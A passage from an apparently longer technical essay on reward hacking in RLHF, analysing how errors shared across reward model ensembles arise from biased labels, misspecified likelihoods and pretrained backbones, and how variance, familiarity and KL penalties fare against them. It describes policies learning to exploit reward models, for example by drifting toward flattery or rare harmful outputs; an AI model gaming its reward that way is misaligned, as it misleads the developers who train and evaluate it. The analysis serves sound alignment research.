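*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* bounds how much best-of-n sampling can gain from such errors. Let $v$ be the variance, across responses, of the error in the averaged reward. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the best-scoring of $K$ responses is overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset. Suppose the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 0.5. With 32 responses, the bound is 2.63 points for one reward model and 1.95 for ten, and adding more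 models cannot bring it below 1.86.

The paper also proves that the particles' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose every particle gives long answers an extra point. The scores would be the same whether long answers really are a point better or every particle overrates them by a point, so the developer needs an outside judgement to tell which is true.

If the outside judge underrates a response, all the reward models appear to overrate it, so noise in the judge looks the same as an error the models share. The earlier estimate that four reward models were equivalent to about one and a half independent ones relied on a learned judge, so it may exaggerate how much their errors overlap.

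Using two judges with independent errors would remove the noise. In the paper's tests, however, ratings by two judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For mathematics, where one judge could check the answer, the paper's guaranteed limit on the error, calculated from 80 pairs of responses, was too loose to be useful. A tight limit would have required about 100,000 pairs.

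### Where shared errors come from

**Biased labels.** Suppose the developer would give flattery a weight of −0.2, but annotators choose as if it were worth 0.3. With the original comparisons, the particles' weights are 0.3 ± 0.9, and the optimal amount of flattery under a variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 0.37 units. This lowers the true reward by 0.07 points. If the developer then collects about 400 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of flattery, the weights narrow to 0.3 ± 0.1. The optimal amount under the penalty rises to 30 units, which lowers the true reward by 6 points.

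The penalty limited the damage from the biased labels only while there was little data. In an earlier section, collapsed particles led to the same 30 units. A better approximation to the posterior would have helped there, but not here, because these particles already describe the annotators' preferences accurately.

The Bradley–Terry likelihood is wrong if annotators sometimes answer without reading, because it has no term for those answers. Suppose annotators choose at random in a tenth of comparisons. Let the true weights be 1 for quality and 0.9 for flattery, and suppose responses differ by three units in the quality comparisons and by one unit in the flattery comparisons, which makes the quality comparisons easier. A three-unit quality difference gives a true lead of 3 points, which should win 95% of the time but now wins 91%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 91% win rate corresponds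 to a lead of 2.28, so the fitted quality weight is 2.28/3 = 0.76. The same calculation gives a flattery weight of 0.80.

With enough data, every particle would wrongly assign more reward to a unit of flattery than to a unit of quality. Adding a rate of random answers to the likelihood would fix this error, but only if the developer thinks to include it.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* makes a different criticism of Bradley–Terry training. Suppose annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding any amount to the reward of every helpful answer and subtracting it from the reward of every refusal leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward model can minimise the loss and still be wrong by any amount about the reward gap between helpful answers and refusals. The paper recommends recording how strongly annotators prefer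 one response.

A posterior should help here. The comparisons contain no evidence about the gap between the two groups, so the gap keeps its full prior uncertainty. Particles with the right spread would disagree about it, and a penalty would discourage the policy from moving between helpful answers and refusals based on a guess.

Particles built on the same pretrained network may share errors inherited from it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For the Gemma models, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens were about relationships, such as "Love", and none were about individual freedom or achievement. For the Llama models, an average of 3.7 were about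 relationships and 2.3 were about individual freedom or achievement.

To test whether the pretrained networks were responsible, they trained LoRA reward models on a Llama and a Gemma network with identical data and settings. With a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two reward models narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. On another dataset, training on roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones.

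One-token answers are a narrow test, and neither preference is clearly an error. But the result suggests that adapters on a single backbone could all inherit its preferences. Combining backbones would reveal preferences that differ between them but could still miss shared ones, since even separately pretrained reward models all learned to reward lists.

In Bayesian terms, the backbone's preferences are part of the prior. Suppose they centre the prior for flattery on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, instead of on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The original comparisons barely change this prior, and the optimal amount of flattery under the variance penalty rises from 0.37 to about 6 units. Unlike bias in the labels, this error would shrink with more comparisons. A wider prior would also help, if the adapters are flexible enough to represent other preferences.

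### When the policy searches for agreement

If every particle shares an error, a penalty on disagreement can lead the policy to it. The table compares two responses under the variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Response | True reward | Shared error | Particles' variance | Mean reward | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good but unusual | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Flattering | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.75 |

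The better response has the higher mean reward, but the flattering one has the higher penalised reward, as it would for any $\lambda$ above about 0.1. This choice recurs many times during training, and the policy drifts towards responses that all the particles overrate.

The penalty can also indirectly limit how much the policy exploits shared errors. For example, very long answers may be so far from the training data that the particles disagree about them and also overrate them on average. Penalising the disagreement discourages the policy from producing these answers, so it exploits the shared overrating less too. The penalty is least useful against errors on responses that resemble the training data, such as errors from biased labels, because the particles were trained on many similar comparisons and tend to agree.

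### What the theorems assume

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking. Suppose a developer draws $n$ reward models independently from a distribution whose mean, for every response, is the true reward. The policy that best optimises their average under a KL penalty then falls short of the ideal policy by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

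The proof has two steps. The shortfall is at most a constant times the typical size of the averaged reward's error on the reference model's responses. When the errors are independent and average to zero, that typical size is at most $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the typical error of one reward model. With a shared error, it becomes

$$\sqrt{\lVert b\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

where $\lVert b\rVert$ is the typical size of the shared error and $\sigma$ now covers only the individual errors. The bound therefore stops shrinking once $\lVert b\rVert$ dominates. The paper acknowledges its assumption and leaves systematic bias to future work. Its constant can also be enormous. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the formula for bounded rewards gives about 5 billion, so the theorem is informative about the rate of improvement but not about the size of the remaining shortfall.

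Draws from an exact posterior don't satisfy the assumption either. They centre on the posterior mean, so in the flattery example adding particles brings their average closer to 0.3, whatever the true weight is. The particles share any resulting error because they are all based on the same comparisons. If the labels, likelihood and prior are correct, the posterior's standard deviation still indicates how large that error is likely to be, so a penalty can be justified even though this theorem doesn't apply.

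*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025), which co-author Lukas summarises on the forum LessWrong, reaches a much less encouraging result. The paper measures a policy's regret from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. It calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below $\epsilon$ on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit $L$.

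A distribution that covers every possible response is safe if $\epsilon$ is small enough, but the required $\epsilon$ is proportional to the probability of the rarest response. For a single-turn task, if that probability is one in a million and the regret limit is 0.1, the paper's guarantee requires an average error of at most about 0.00000007 of the reward's range. Most possible responses from a language model are far rarer than one in a million.

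For any fixed $\epsilon$, many realistic distributions are unsafe. Lukas gives the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such answers are so rare in the training data that a reward model can score them highly with almost no effect on its average error, and a policy can then learn to produce them. If $\epsilon$ is 1% and there are 100 bad policies whose outputs don't overlap, no distribution is safe, because at least one policy's outputs must make up no more than 1% of the data.

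This worst-case result shows that a bad reward model can fit the data, not that training is likely to find one. A good posterior would include reward models that score the emoji answers highly and others that don't, so the particles would disagree about those answers. The theorem is a strong argument against relying on one reward model, but it applies to a posterior only if something else, such as the shared backbone, makes all the particles extrapolate in the same way.

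### Would other safeguards catch a shared error?

A developer could penalise unfamiliar responses directly, without measuring disagreement between reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this with one reward model and a small second network, the predictor. The predictor learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy. It is less accurate on unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the predictor's squared error from the reward.

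They tested the method with best-of-n sampling from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the predictor only on answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The peak in the table is the highest accuracy at any number of responses up to 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model, peak | Reward model, 512 responses | Penalty alone, 512 | Both, 512 |
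|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar response worked almost as well there, and better on the other two benchmarks. The reward model was evidently poor at these tasks, so the results may not carry over to a good one. Yu and colleagues also found that a more accurate predictor made the method slightly worse, because the predictor reproduced the features of unusual responses too well.

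Such a penalty can catch a shared error if the responses are unfamiliar. Even if every particle overrates the emoji answers, the predictor will probably do badly on those answers, so the penalty would still apply. It would do little about biased labels that favour ordinary flattery, because flattering answers can be familiar. It would also discourage good answers of a new kind. These experiments only involved choosing among responses from a fixed policy, so they don't show whether a policy could learn to exploit the predictor too.

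Collecting new comparisons on the policy's own outputs goes further, because it can correct the rewards themselves. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, and training the reward model on the data from all rounds worked best. Averaging the rewards of successive reward models was no better than using the latest one. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most robust choice, as policies that continued from an overoptimised one often failed to recover.

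New comparisons can remove a shared error that comes from missing data or from the backbone. In the example where the backbone centred the prior on 0.5, about 400 comparisons by annotators who share the developer's weight of −0.2 would move the particles' mean to about −0.13, and the policy would stop adding flattery. If the annotators had the bias described earlier, 400 comparisons would instead cluster the particles more tightly around the wrong weight. Wolf and colleagues couldn't observe this effect, because the same gold model supplied the labels and scored the results.

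Labelling the outputs on which the particles disagree most would miss those that all of them overrate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes that Gleave and Irving found this kind of selection no better than random selection for language reward models. At least some of the new comparisons should therefore use a random sample of the policy's outputs.

A KL penalty limits every change to the policy, including changes that exploit a shared error. Its effect depends strongly on the coefficient $\beta$. Suppose the reference model uses a certain style in one of every million responses, every particle overrates that style by one point, and all other responses get equal rewards. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the style by $e^{1/\beta}$.

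| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Share of responses in the overrated style |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

If the particles disagreed about the style with a variance of 2, a variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ would cancel the extra point, and the style would stay at one in a million for any $\beta$. But when all the particles make the same mistake, only the KL penalty has any effect.

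That protection also limits improvement, because the KL penalty restricts good changes as much as bad ones. Suppose that quality and flattery in the reference model's responses both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the particles that learned a flattery weight of 0.3 ± 0.1 from biased labels, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 reduces the policy's average flattery from 2.7 units to 0.3, but also reduces its average quality from 9.5 to 1.

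A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* extends its negative result to RLHF with a KL penalty, provided that for every prompt the reference model gives some bad response a low enough probability. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proves a related result for direct preference optimisation and similar methods. In its example there are three possible responses, and a poor one happens to win the only comparison it appears in. With at least 10% probability, the trained policy falls short of the best available one by more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, even though the best policy is close to the initial model.

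The error in their example comes from too little data, so particles with the right spread would score the poor response differently. If every particle shared the error, their scores would be similar, so agreement between particles is not a good reason to loosen the KL penalty.
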